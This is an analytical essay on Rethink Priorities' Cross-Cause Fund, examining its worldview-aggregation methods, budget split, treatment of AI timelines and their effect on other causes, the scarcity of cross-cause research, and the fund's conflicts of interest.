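According to the walkthrough, the 80% credence in the skeptical view makes no practical difference here. That is true at 80%, but if the credence were a little over 95%, the expected harm would outweigh the expected gain and GiveWell would get everything. The AI fund is far more sensitive to the donor's credences, since its average is positive only if the credence in the neutral profile is above 96%.

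Both methods have a serious weakness. Averaging scores lets whichever view involves the largest numbers decide, even if the donor finds it implausible. It also needs the shared scale that Coefficient Giving doubts worldviews have. Credence-weighting avoids both problems but ignores how strongly each view favors its first choice. Suppose a donor is evenly torn between two worldviews:

| Worldview | Fund X | Fund Y | Fund Z |
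|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Credence-weighting divides the money between X and Z, which yields an average value of 5 per dollar under each worldview. Giving all the money to Y yields 9 per dollar under both.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* favors bargaining methods, which can find such compromises. In the textbook version of Nash bargaining, each worldview has a delegate, and we choose the budget that maximizes the product of the delegates' gains over what they would get without a deal. If no deal means that nobody gives anything, the product is 9 × 9 = 81 for Y and 5 × 5 = 25 for the even split. Multiplying all of one delegate's scores by a trillion would multiply every product by a trillion and leave the ranking unchanged, so a worldview cannot dominate just because its numbers are large.

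But the result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In the 80/20 case, the skeptical delegate thinks that funding Sentinel Bio does enormous harm. If failure means that nobody gives anything, that delegate can refuse any deal that gives more than a tiny amount to biosecurity, and nearly all the money goes to GiveWell. If failure means that each delegate spends a share equal to the donor's credence, no deal improves on 80/20 for both of them. Bargaining therefore avoids an arbitrary choice about the scale of the scores but requires an arbitrary choice about what happens without a deal.

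Rethink Priorities is unsure which method is best, so it gives each one a credence and averages their budgets using those credences as weights. In the 80/20 case, a donor with equal credence in credence-weighting and in maximizing expected choiceworthiness would give GiveWell 40% and Sentinel Bio 60%. The donor's opinion about methods then matters as much as their opinion about risk. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* advises against putting more than 50% on any one method. Davis, the chief executive, told readers that he chose the fund's methods himself.

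Averaging the budgets is a sensible precaution, but it is a form of credence-weighting applied to methods, so someone who rejects credence-weighting for moral views could reject averaging for the same reasons.

### Changes since the launch

Rethink Priorities has already revised several parts of the model:

| Part of the model | At launch | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |
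| Distant effects | One discount factor per period | Separate wash-out and cluelessness factors per period |
| Animals | One weight per species | A probability of mattering at all, and a weight if they do |
| Effects of AI | One discount on funds outside AI | A multiplier for each fund |
| Basic unit | A year of human life | A year lived with a disability |

Wash-out means a project's effects fade, or the future turns out to be smaller than expected. Cluelessness means any guess about whether those effects are good or bad would be arbitrary, which is the worry behind Tomasik's chains of side effects. The old discount factors combined these two doubts with a third reason for ignoring the distant future, the moral view that people who do not exist yet matter less. The new version can represent someone who is confident that preventing a war has effects in 200 years but has no idea whether they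 are good.

The change for animals matters to risk-averse donors. The Moral Weight Project multiplied each animal's welfare range by the probability that the animal can feel anything. That method gives the same average weight to a hen that certainly feels half as much as a person and a hen that has a 50% chance of feeling as much as a person and a 50% chance of feeling nothing. Helping the second hen might achieve nothing, and donors who dislike that risk can now give it less weight.

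### The recommended split

Rethink Priorities published a budget split at launch, dated 18 May 2026. Readers of the announcement put animal welfare's share at 46%, and one of them, Nick Laing, put the EA Animal Welfare Fund alone at 13%. Another reader complained that animals received 2.5 times as much as people, and AI risk twice as much as public health. Those ratios imply about 18% for global health and 36% for catastrophic risks. This reader seems to have counted pandemics and nuclear war under AI risk, so the AI fund's own share was probably well below 36%.

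On its website, Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* warns donors to have less confidence in the split among the three catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the allocation. The March figures support this warning, since the AI fund receives no money in any of the walkthrough's six scenarios.

Rethink Priorities says that animals receive so much of the budget because there are so many of them, some campaigns help each one very cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophes. Their share is limited because some worldviews put future people first, others give animals little weight, and animal funds can absorb less money than global health funds before their returns fall.

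These are good reasons for an animal fund to score well under many worldviews, but they do not determine a figure like 46%. Under credence-weighting, the budget mostly follows the donor's credences. The simulations affect which funds come first under each worldview and how soon their returns fall. In the walkthrough's last scenario, worldviews that favor animals have a combined credence of 40%, and animal funds receive exactly 40% of $100 million. Sentinel Bio gets 27%, the nuclear fund 18% and GiveWell 15%.

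Rethink Priorities says AI does not get the whole budget because AI projects often have a low chance of success, other programs help people today, and even slight risk aversion favors a mixed budget. An expected value should already account for the low chance of success. Any spending on the present helps people today, but that does not show that it does more good than spending on AI. Risk aversion is the best of the three reasons, but in the March data the AI fund ranks below Sentinel Bio even without it, because the model includes expected harms from AI work.

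Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, following its recommended split. If the launch percentages still applied, about $320,000 of that went to animals. Rethink Priorities charges no fee. It aims to pass on donations within eight weeks when a recipient fund has good opportunities ready, but it holds some money back because a recommended share can be several times a recipient fund's current budget.

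The split was calculated for $200 million, almost 300 times what the fund had to distribute. Rethink Priorities justifies this by treating each gift as part of one very large donor's giving. That makes sense if other donors follow the same advice. If they don't, the next $700,000 should go to whichever funds are best given the money they already have. In the walkthrough, a donor with $10 million gives it all to Sentinel Bio, while one who copies the $100 million split sends 40% to the nuclear fund. The loss here is tiny because the two funds' scores are so close, but it could be large for funds whose scores differ more.

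Rethink Priorities also argues that building such a model is worth the cost. It says that when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on modeling. This is a mistake, since 0.001% of $500 million is only $5,000. Covering the $1 million would take a 0.2% improvement. That is still a low threshold if causes differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten or more, but the model has to direct much more than $700,000 to justify that spending.

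### Guesses that move the money

Rethink Priorities admits that nobody knows how to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and that small changes can shift a significant part of the budget. In the walkthrough, Sentinel Bio scores less than 1% higher than the nuclear fund. If a fund's score is proportional to its field's share of the risk, raising the nuclear share from 10% to 10.1% would put the nuclear fund first. No expert could defend or dispute that change, but it would move a worldview's first $10 million to a different cause.

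All three catastrophic-risk scores also depend on the time-of-perils assumption. Staff said they adopted it largely because people in the field share it and because it makes the distant future easier to model. If the risk stayed constant, as in Thorstad's simple model, removing all of this century's risk would add only 800 billion years of life at today's population, so no fund could score anywhere near 10^31. The staff hope to include other patterns of risk later, which would probably change the results more than better estimates of what any fund does would.

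Readers asked why the model includes effects after 500 years but leaves out soil animals, which cage-free campaigns may affect by changing how much land is used to grow feed. Staff answered that researchers have methods for modeling extinction and broadly agree that preventing it is good, but that nobody knows whether more farmland is good or bad for ants. This answer overstates the agreement about extinction. Gloor and others at the Foundational Research Institute doubted that preventing extinction reduces suffering, and someone with their values would need a worldview in which humanity's survival can count as a loss.

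The threshold in the skeptical profile is another judgment call. If the profile counted everything up to the 99.9th percentile and nothing above it, the invented project would keep nine-tenths of its possible gain and score 4 instead of −5.1. The choice to discount extreme gains but not extreme harms matters more. Discounting both would bring the project's score close to zero. GiveWell would probably still rank first, but catastrophic-risk work would look nearly worthless rather than disastrous, and the profile would no longer count so heavily against the AI fund under methods that average scores. Discounting only gains may make sense for a charity's own claims, since charities have more reason to exaggerate their benefits than their harms, but the harms here come from Rethink Priorities' own simulations.

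The model also has to give each option a single number, which suits utilitarianism better than other moral theories. Rethink Priorities describes its versions of those other theories as proxies for what they would recommend. For example, multiplying harms by five might stand in for a duty not to cause deaths. A program that saves 600 people and kills 100 would then score 600 − 500 = 100 and pass. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill some people to save others would reject the program even if it saved 6,000. A larger multiplier only raises the number of people the program must save to pass. The model leaves out virtue ethics altogether. One reader thought the fund's 60% credence in consequentialism was too high and could not find his preferred theory among the options.

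Two more simplifications affect AI in particular. The model treats grants as separate, but several groups often lobby the same government, and one clumsy campaign can damage the others' chances. It also represents diminishing returns as a single decline in effectiveness, without distinguishing whether extra money is more likely to achieve nothing or more likely to backfire. That difference would matter a great deal to a risk-averse donor.

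Rethink Priorities tells donors to treat the allocation as its best current answer and accepts that many nearby splits are just as defensible. It promised a detailed sensitivity analysis but was still preparing it after it had started distributing money. Until the analysis appears, donors can change one input at a time in the Donor Compass. They cannot change the simulated harms of AI work, which the March scores suggest are decisive for the AI fund, because Rethink Priorities fixes every fund's cost-effectiveness in advance.

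## If AI may soon transform the world, do other causes lose their value?

A donor who expects AI to do most human work within a few years may wonder whether anything else is worth funding. Rethink Priorities' worldview team often heard this doubt from people working outside AI, and some potential funders shared it. Clatterbuck, a member of the team, distinguishes two versions of the doubt. AI might undercut other projects, so they achieve little or nothing, or AI work might outweigh them by doing more good, even if they achieve as much as before. The team mostly argued against the first version, which comes in optimistic, pessimistic and agnostic forms.

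### If AI goes well

If people build AI that far exceeds their own abilities and does what they want, it might design a lifelong malaria vaccine and a way to grow meat that costs less than chicken. Bed nets and barn reforms would then have provided a few years' relief from problems that were about to disappear, while AI safety work would have helped end them permanently.

But a project may deliver most of its benefits within a few years. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) puts the chance of transformative AI within about six years at 50% or more. If the chance is exactly 50%, spread as a constant chance of about 11% each year, and a project's benefits stop when transformative AI arrives, a malaria net that lasts about three years still provides about 85% of the protection it otherwise would. Under the same assumptions, a reform whose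 benefits arrive in 20 years keeps only 10% of its value.

AI may also take a while to solve these problems after it arrives. Doctors already have excellent drugs for HIV, but American political decisions removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. Clatterbuck's team suggests asking whether a project needs cultural or legal change as well as inventions, and whether its opponents will have AI too. Meat companies will use AI to defend their business, whereas nobody profits from making malaria harder to treat. An AI that follows most people's present wishes might make factory farming cheaper and larger.

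The team had also argued that cultured meat would need years of factory building. A reader replied that AI could skip much of the research and that rich investors could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. The team conceded this, so its case now depends on whether people and governments would accept the product. The team admits that a very low price might change attitudes quickly. Nobody has good evidence on whether it would, so a donor who funds slow reforms for farm animals has more reason to worry about AI than one who funds bed nets.

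### If AI goes badly

The pessimistic argument is that if AI is likely to kill everyone soon, saving a child from malaria this year gives her only a few more years, and the best way to help poor people, or anyone else, is to prevent the catastrophe.

How much value other causes lose depends on how likely AI is to transform the world. Toby Ord once put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. People don't abandon all other work because of the nuclear risk, and Clatterbuck's team thinks the AI risk differs only in degree. If the risk from AI is 10%, other work keeps its value in the other 90% of cases.

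Suppose a bed net saves a child who would then live another 60 years, but there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone six years from now. The expected gain is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 6 = 54.6 years, 9% less than without the risk. With a 50% chance of extinction, it is 33 years, or 45% less. A hen who leaves her cage next year gets the full benefit in either case. If AI goes well, the child lives to benefit from it, perhaps for much longer than 60 years.

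### If nobody can tell

A donor who expects AI to bring neither paradise nor extinction may still think it will make today's plans obsolete. That donor could save the money and spend it later with far better information, rather than fund a strategy now that may stop making sense in 2029.

The team replies that waiting for better information is always tempting, and that some knowledge, such as what makes chickens suffer, will probably stay useful. If donors stop funding a field, its experts will leave and nobody will be able to adapt the work later. The same uncertainty applies to AI safety, since current research may not apply to future systems.

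The team is less convincing when it suggests that unpredictable effects may cancel out. These effects cancel out only if AI is as likely to help a project as to hinder it, and by as much. Tomasik refuses to assume this at the start of his argument about side effects.

Short AI timelines can also be a reason to spend sooner. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist with no technical skills to offer AI safety, argues that if superintelligence goes horribly, he will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need his help much. He sees both possibilities as reasons to give to global health now.

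### Undercut or outweighed?

One reader thought the team had answered the wrong question. He wrote that the main reason to put AI first is that it matters so much, which could be true even if AI did not reduce the value of other causes. Clatterbuck replied that she doubts AI work always outweighs the alternatives, and that donors should also consider what others fund and what they themselves are good at. But the team had deliberately left out an overall comparison between AI and other causes, so its essay gives little reason to reject the reader's view.

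The reader also doubted that many projects look better once a donor takes AI into account. Clatterbuck's team gave two possible examples. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons is only moderately useful while few people know how to make such weapons, but it becomes more important if AI can teach others. Banning a farming technology is more valuable if AI would otherwise use it to make factory farms more intensive.

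Another reader suggested the moderate claim that AI removes 50 to 90% of the value of other work. The team answered that no single percentage suits every project. Even if one did, it would rarely determine where to give. If AI halves the value of nets, that changes a donor's choice only if nets were previously better than an AI grant by less than a factor of two. Estimates of what AI grants achieve are uncertain by much more than a factor of two, as the lobbying example based on ControlAI's figures showed.

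### From one discount to a multiplier for each fund

At launch, Rethink Priorities' model used a 40% AI discount to allow for AI cancelling or reducing the effects of other work. The discount applied even to the biosecurity and nuclear weapons funds. Davis told readers of the announcement that, to set the figure, he had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, some of them at AI companies, and then used his own judgment. He called it an approximation with no rigorous model behind it.

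The reader who had asked about the discount doubted that nearly half the money should go to ordinary animal projects when AI was advancing so fast. Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would not move much more money to AI. That sounds surprising, but the scores in Rethink Priorities' walkthrough, which sets the discount at zero, help to explain it. The table shows them after a 90% cut to every fund except the AI fund:

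| Fund | Neutral profile | Upside skeptical profile |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^30 | −5.18 × 10^28 |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^30 | −5.21 × 10^28 |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 2,002 | 1,980 |

Under the neutral profile, Sentinel Bio is still just ahead at a 90% discount, and the AI fund would overtake it at about 90.2%. The AI fund would probably get a share even at 90%, because the other two funds' scores fall as they receive money. Under the skeptical profile, no discount can help the AI fund, because its score is negative and GiveWell's stays positive however much it shrinks. A donor who thinks AI grants do harm on balance has no reason to fund them just because other grants have become less useful.

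Davis added that a 90% discount lowers the total for catastrophic risks, probably because it also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. This can't be the whole explanation, because the discount applies equally to animals and global health, and an equal cut doesn't change how those funds rank. Another part may be that, according to *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*, only worldviews that see a meaningful chance of a near-term AI catastrophe apply the discount. If those worldviews tend to favor biosecurity, a higher discount shrinks their scores and gives them less influence wherever the model averages scores across worldviews.

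The same reader objected that charities are "sticky", meaning their staff and habits are hard to redirect. He thought biosecurity experts would find new roles during an AI transition more easily than animal advocates. Davis had argued that a gift to an animal fund doesn't commit the fund to today's projects forever, and that AI might make it much cheaper to monitor conditions on farms. He accepted that biosecurity might deserve a different discount, partly because some AI disasters would involve engineered diseases, which protective equipment would help against.

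He also thought it was less important to change the 40% figure than to distinguish work that achieves less from work that may achieve nothing, and to account for when each cause's benefits arrive. The distinction matters to risk-averse donors, who would rather lose 40% of a project's value for certain than face a 40% chance of losing all of it.

The current version, described in Rethink Priorities' methodology, has a separate AI multiplier for each fund. A multiplier of 0.6 has the same effect as the old discount, and one above 1 means that AI makes the fund's work more valuable. For example, AI might have a 30% chance of making a biosecurity program useless, a 50% chance of leaving it unchanged and a 20% chance of tripling its value. The multiplier is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, even though AI is more likely to make the program useless than to improve it. The model accounts separately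 for the possibility that human extinction cuts a fund's effects short.

Giving each fund its own multiplier solves the problem of treating all causes alike, but only part of the problem of timing, because a fund's multiplier is the same whether its grants pay off next year or in 2050. A user could instead lower the wash-out factors for later periods, but the same factors apply to every fund.

### What funders outside AI have done

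By 2026 some grantmakers thought their own fields were adapting too slowly. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that Coefficient Giving published that June, acknowledges that the vast majority of the funder's work on health, science and economic growth does not focus on the possibility of transformative AI. Mousa, the program officer who wrote it, notes that global health philanthropy has usually assumed that the future will resemble the past. The call invited research on how health funders should respond to AI, and projects to help poorer countries cope with its effects on jobs. Arizona State University's notice of the call (2026) gives the budget as $10 million to $30 million. That is 1 to 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to GiveWell's recommendations in the same year, so most of the money still goes to work that assumes the future will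 resemble the past.

Ambitious Impact has changed less. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact’s Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, from September 2025, Savoie answered questions about the coming year's charities for animals, global health, climate and better philanthropy, and AI timelines did not come up. He said he discounts uncertain expected-value estimates because better evidence usually moves them closer to no effect. That is a reason to distrust dramatic claims about AI, but a charity whose plan assumes 20 ordinary years is still at risk if those claims are true. Ambitious Impact became interested in how AI affects growth in poorer countries in June 2026.

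Founders Pledge does not seem to have said publicly how its climate grants should change if AI may soon transform the world. This matters because some of these grants, such as those for preventing new coal plants, do much of their good over decades.

Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, gives the most specific advice. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulation may become the main obstacle, so donors should put more money into policy work now. He also thinks that if transformative AI arrives soon, projects outside funders' usual strategies might be 10 to 100 times as good as the funders' minimum standard. Such estimates should be discounted heavily because they depend on that timing and on guesses about what AI will do. He wrote the piece quickly and was about 70% confident in some version of his main claim.

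A commenter asked why someone with Conrad's views would stay outside AI, and Conrad said he had been asking himself the same thing. He thought experienced staff from AI nonprofits would probably make better AI grants than he would, but he admitted that staying might be a form of denial. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* raises a similar concern about the whole movement, that talk of sticking to principles can become an excuse for keeping its existing causes. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argues that not everyone needs to move to AI safety, but every cause should include AI in its plans.

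### What fast progress changes

Conrad's case for short timelines is stronger than it would have been a year earlier. Leading forecasters have moved their dates closer. METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete, is building harder tests because Anthropic's Mythos model did so well on the existing ones. Conrad also cites AI companies' predictions that their systems will soon improve themselves, though the companies have an interest in saying so.

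This evidence is mostly about what AI can do, especially in software, and much less about how fast hospitals, farms and governments will change. Mousa has written about why AI hasn't yet replaced radiologists, according to a newsletter from Open Philanthropy. If there is a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it makes a particular project worthless, the project loses 30% of its expected value. If both probabilities were about 95%, it would lose about 90%.

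Short timelines alone also don't determine which AI work to fund. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that donors should weigh the probability of each timeline against how much their money could achieve in it. Cotton-Barratt made a similar argument in 2015.

The same reasoning helps a donor choose between grants within a cause. Suppose one animal grant does 5 units of good almost immediately, and another does 10 but only if transformative AI takes more than five years to arrive. The quick grant is better only if the chance of transformative AI within five years is above 50%. Conrad's range for that chance is 25 to 60%, so even someone who accepts his view of AI could reasonably choose either grant.

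## How much cause comparison is done, and has it changed where money goes?

In March 2025, Rethink Priorities' staff estimated that about 220 people in the effective altruism movement worked on setting priorities, and that only about four of them were comparing interventions across causes. When Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund a year later, it cited this 2% share as evidence that such research had received too little investment.

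### The count behind the 2%

The estimate comes from *Doing prioritization better*, in which the Worldview Investigations team distinguished ranking interventions within a cause, ranking whole causes, and ranking interventions across causes. The team used staff pages and brief conversations to estimate how many full-time staff ten organizations had on each task:

| Organization | Within a cause | Whole causes | Across causes |
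|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GiveWell | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GovAI, which studies AI governance | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| EA Funds, which makes grants in several causes | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
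| Ambitious Impact | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Share of total** | **89.4%** | **8.8%** | **1.8%** |

GiveWell's 39 are the researchers listed on its website, about half of its employees. Animal Charity Evaluators' 12 are all its staff except four in operations. Rethink Priorities' own staff make up 3.3 of the 3.9 in the last column, and three of those are on the team that did the count.

Some of the choices are debatable. The 59 at Open Philanthropy include 45 people whose main job is making grants. The team also counted all of GovAI's researchers and 15 people at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Rethink Priorities then sponsored, although much of their work is studying policy rather than ranking options. It put all five people at 80,000 Hours in the first column because that organization had just decided to concentrate on AI. The Global Priorities Institute closed four months after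 the count. Changing these choices one at a time gives:

| Change | Across causes | Across causes plus whole causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Leave out the 45 grantmakers and both AI policy groups | 3.0% | 18.1% |
| Count 80,000 Hours as it was before its decision | 2.2% | 12.4% |
| Leave out the Global Priorities Institute | 1.6% | 3.5% |

The 2% figure is therefore fairly stable, but it covers only one kind of cause comparison. The share for cause comparison more broadly was about 11% in March 2025. It probably fell by two-thirds that summer, because one institute employed most of the people who ranked whole causes.

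A reader pointed out that the result also depends on how broadly the team defines a cause. If farmed and wild animals were separate causes, some of the work in the first column would move to the second. The team replied that people who choose between two kinds of animal work are still not comparing either with nuclear security. The count also omits Founders Pledge, the Center on Long-Term Risk and everything individuals work out for themselves, which the team thought might be most of the movement's thinking about causes. Davis argues in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy* that every funder who commits to one cause has compared it with others, usually without any explicit analysis.

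The launch announcement omitted that the count covered ten organizations and described the 2% as a share of the whole movement's resources for setting priorities. Rethink Priorities also had an interest in the figure, since it was asking donors to fund this research. A small share does not show that the work is underfunded. The two tasks don't need equal numbers of researchers, because three people can compare causes using estimates that GiveWell's 39 researchers have already produced. Whether the work needs more money depends on how much one more researcher would improve donors' decisions, which the team suggested studying for each kind of work.

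### What was missing in 2020

In 2020 a former organizer of the movement's London community complained that hardly anyone was doing this research. The organizer scored five kinds of work out of ten, for a total of 14 out of 50:

| Research wanted | Score in 2020 | Progress since |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of many possible causes | 5 | Rethink Priorities compares eight funds in three causes |
| Priorities under different moral views | 0 | Donors can enter their own views in the Moral Parliament and the Donor Compass |
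| Advice for people with political power or influence instead of money | 2 | Little, because the new tools divide budgets |
| Evidence on policy and economic growth, beyond randomized trials | 1 | Coefficient Giving and Ambitious Impact both assess such work |
| Practical research on the long-term future | 6 | The CURVE reports tested the main assumptions but could not settle them |

The second row has improved most. While running the London group, the organizer struggled to find anything to give people who were not close to utilitarianism. Such people could now read Rethink Priorities' report on contractualism, though its budget model still suits utilitarians best.

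The organizer also feared that the movement would only ever consider global development, animal welfare and extinction. Six years later, the Cross-Cause Fund covers almost exactly those causes. When it launched the fund, Rethink Priorities had nearly finished comparing climate work with global health work and had commissioned a first review of work to protect democracy. An official choosing between a career in AI policy and one in nuclear arms control would still find little help.

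One explanation for the neglect was that research alone does not change where money goes. A large funder can act on its own findings, but an independent group has to find an audience and persuade it. The organizer suggested getting a large funder to promise in advance to use the results.

### Money directed and money influenced

Money that a group controls is the easiest to trace. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, and Founders Pledge directed tens of millions. But Coefficient Giving divides its money between causes by judgment, and Founders Pledge's split follows its donors' preferences. The Cross-Cause Fund used an explicit cause-comparison model to divide its first round, which Webster reported was $700,000. That is about 0.07% of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Nobody has reported where the fund's donors would otherwise have given, so the change in where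 money went may be even smaller.

Rethink Priorities has mostly tried to influence how other people spend their money. For its 2019 impact survey, it asked 110 funders and other decision-makers in its fields whether its work had affected them, and 47 replied. Of these, 27 said it had changed their beliefs. That is 57% of those who replied, or 25% of everyone asked if those who didn't reply were unaffected. Respondents reported that its work had influenced 7 donations, 13 changes in research and 22 other actions, mostly unspecified. None had hired anyone or started a charity because of it.

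The survey did not give the size of the donations, so the seven could have been worth a few hundred dollars or many millions. To check the answers, it included a climate change project that did not exist. Five people said they had heard of it, but none said it had changed their beliefs, which suggests that the answers about influence were more reliable than those about recognition. Studies of corporate campaigns for animals influenced the most actions. PriorityWiki, a library of research on choosing between causes, changed nobody's beliefs or actions, and only one of the five people who rated it found it useful.

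Later claims were larger but harder to check. Drawing on surveys, interviews and informal records, Davis (2020) reported in *Rethink Priorities 2020 impact and 2021 strategy* that the group had influenced donors and organizations that help farmed animals. Rethink Priorities (2021) claimed to have moved several million dollars to better approaches to animal welfare in the European Union. In 2023, Norman and Wong estimated that it had influenced tens of millions of dollars since 2018. Rethink Priorities also estimated that its research in 2023 had directly informed more than $10 million of other organizations' grants, about as much as it spent that year.

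A report can inform a grant without changing it much. Suppose a report raises the chance that a funder makes a $10 million grant from 80% to 90%. The report has moved $1 million in expectation (0.1 × $10 million). If that money would otherwise have gone to something 80% as good, the gain is equivalent to only $200,000 of the grant. The funder, the researchers and the charity may each count the full $10 million in their results.

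For 2025, Davis and colleagues listed 180 pieces of research and support for decision-makers with budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. The budget figure doesn't show how much of that money moved. Rethink Priorities was developing a better way to track its effects and planned to present the results in 2026.

### What funders say

Open Philanthropy expected some of the research to affect its choice of causes. In 2021 it recommended $315,500 for work on which animals matter morally and how much. It thought the results might help it prioritize across causes and update the assumptions behind worldview diversification, according to the grant description copied on Longterm Wiki. In 2023 it recommended two more grants, totaling $670,000. According to Longterm Wiki, these had the narrower aim of informing its choice of causes within global health and wellbeing.

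These statements explain why a funder paid for research, but not what it did afterwards. When Simnegar used the finished welfare ranges to argue for moving most near-term money to animals, Open Philanthropy defended its existing split. Coefficient Giving has since attributed its biggest changes to its growing assets and progress in AI. It has not publicly attributed any of them to an outside comparison of causes.

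The EA Animal Welfare Fund offers better evidence because it describes effects that have already happened. It credits Rethink Priorities with a foundational role in making insects, shrimp and wild animals priorities, and says the research prompted other organizations to act and informed funders. The fund was explaining why it was giving Rethink Priorities $214,678, so it had some reason to describe the work favorably. The change it describes is also a shift of attention between kinds of animals. There is much less evidence that research has moved money between helping animals, helping people and preventing catastrophes.

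### The dispute over bias

Once Rethink Priorities was dividing donors' money itself, its researchers' preferences mattered more. Nick Laing, a reader of the launch announcement, asked the AI Claude to assess the past work of the team members listed on Rethink Priorities' website. He concluded that half of them had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none had a special interest in global health. Two had been deeply involved in the Moral Weight Project. He thought the team should have been more balanced because Rethink Priorities' model relies on so many subjective judgments.

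Davis replied that every organization in effective altruism, including his own, is biased on this question, and that this is why Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions. He also said that Laing had the wrong list. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started in global health research, and the global health team had commented on the model. Laing's mistake was understandable, because another reader traced the list to a page that the fund's website linked to as its team page.

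Davis thought counting staff backgrounds was a crude guide. If many GiveWell researchers had worked on malaria, he argued, GiveWell might have hired them because malaria is important to its work. He added that choices about attitudes to risk do not clearly favor one cause, and that researchers often can't predict how an input will affect the final budget. People in all three causes had complained to him that Rethink Priorities was too friendly to other causes, though he accepted that this did not prove the complaints wrong. He asked critics to name specific inputs that were too high or too low.

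Laing answered that excellent economists such as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman often reached opposite conclusions because they started from different assumptions. No other group was building a comparable model, so readers had nothing to check this one's results against. He also found Rethink Priorities polite but rarely willing to change its mind.

Checking individual inputs has partly worked. A reader's questions about the estimate for cage-free campaigns led Laura Duffy to correct the upper end of its range from 22 to 29 hens per dollar. The discount for diminishing returns in the same estimate was uneven and favored animals. Laing might have predicted this, but one example does not establish a pattern.

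However, a team can favor one cause without making any single choice that looks wrong. Suppose an estimate is the product of ten inputs, and for each one the researchers choose a defensible value that is 10% too favorable to the same cause. The estimate will be about 2.6 times what it should be (1.1^10). Laing's concern about the team therefore still applies even if every assumption is public.

A better test would be for people who favor different causes to fill in the inputs separately. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell did something similar when they assessed samples of each other's grants, and their assessments of Coefficient Giving's grants differed by a factor of three. Comparing the teams' backgrounds could not have measured this difference in judgment.

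### Who evaluates whom

Rethink Priorities has financial ties to the organizations behind seven of the eight funds it compares. It has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and Coefficient Giving, which runs the Lead Exposure Action Fund. It has also done paid research for GiveWell. The eighth, Sentinel Bio, does not appear in its disclosures.

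The launch announcement listed these ties without amounts. It also disclosed that a staff member advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund but takes no part in its decisions about Rethink Priorities. When Laing asked, Davis added that he had been a manager of that fund, that two former colleagues worked at the Lead Exposure Action Fund, and that others worked at Longview and elsewhere in Coefficient Giving. He said that none of the former staff had influenced the choice of funds. The conflicts statement published with the first distribution listed the grants and paid research again but omitted the adviser and the former staff.

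These ties don't obviously favor one cause, because Rethink Priorities has funders in all three, but they may make it harder to give any of the three a score of zero. If the launch percentages still applied, the EA Animal Welfare Fund received about $91,000 from the first round, less than half of what it had recently granted to Rethink Priorities. The larger risk is probably that an unfavorable score would damage Rethink Priorities' relationship with a funder of its other research.

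The team behind the model also depends on large funders. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) lists the Worldview Investigations team among the programs that shared a $2.1 million grant. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) records another $166,000 for that team from Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Rethink Priorities may add that fund to its model, along with several others where its former staff or board members have worked.

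Public records can't show every such tie. Grantable, a website that compiles American tax filings, lists 2024 grants to Rethink Priorities of $5.1 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $3.2 million from the National Philanthropic Trust. Both manage giving accounts for many donors, so the filings don't identify whose money it was. Some of the money may have been for projects that Rethink Priorities sponsors. Only Rethink Priorities could say how much of its research budget comes from the organizations it scores.
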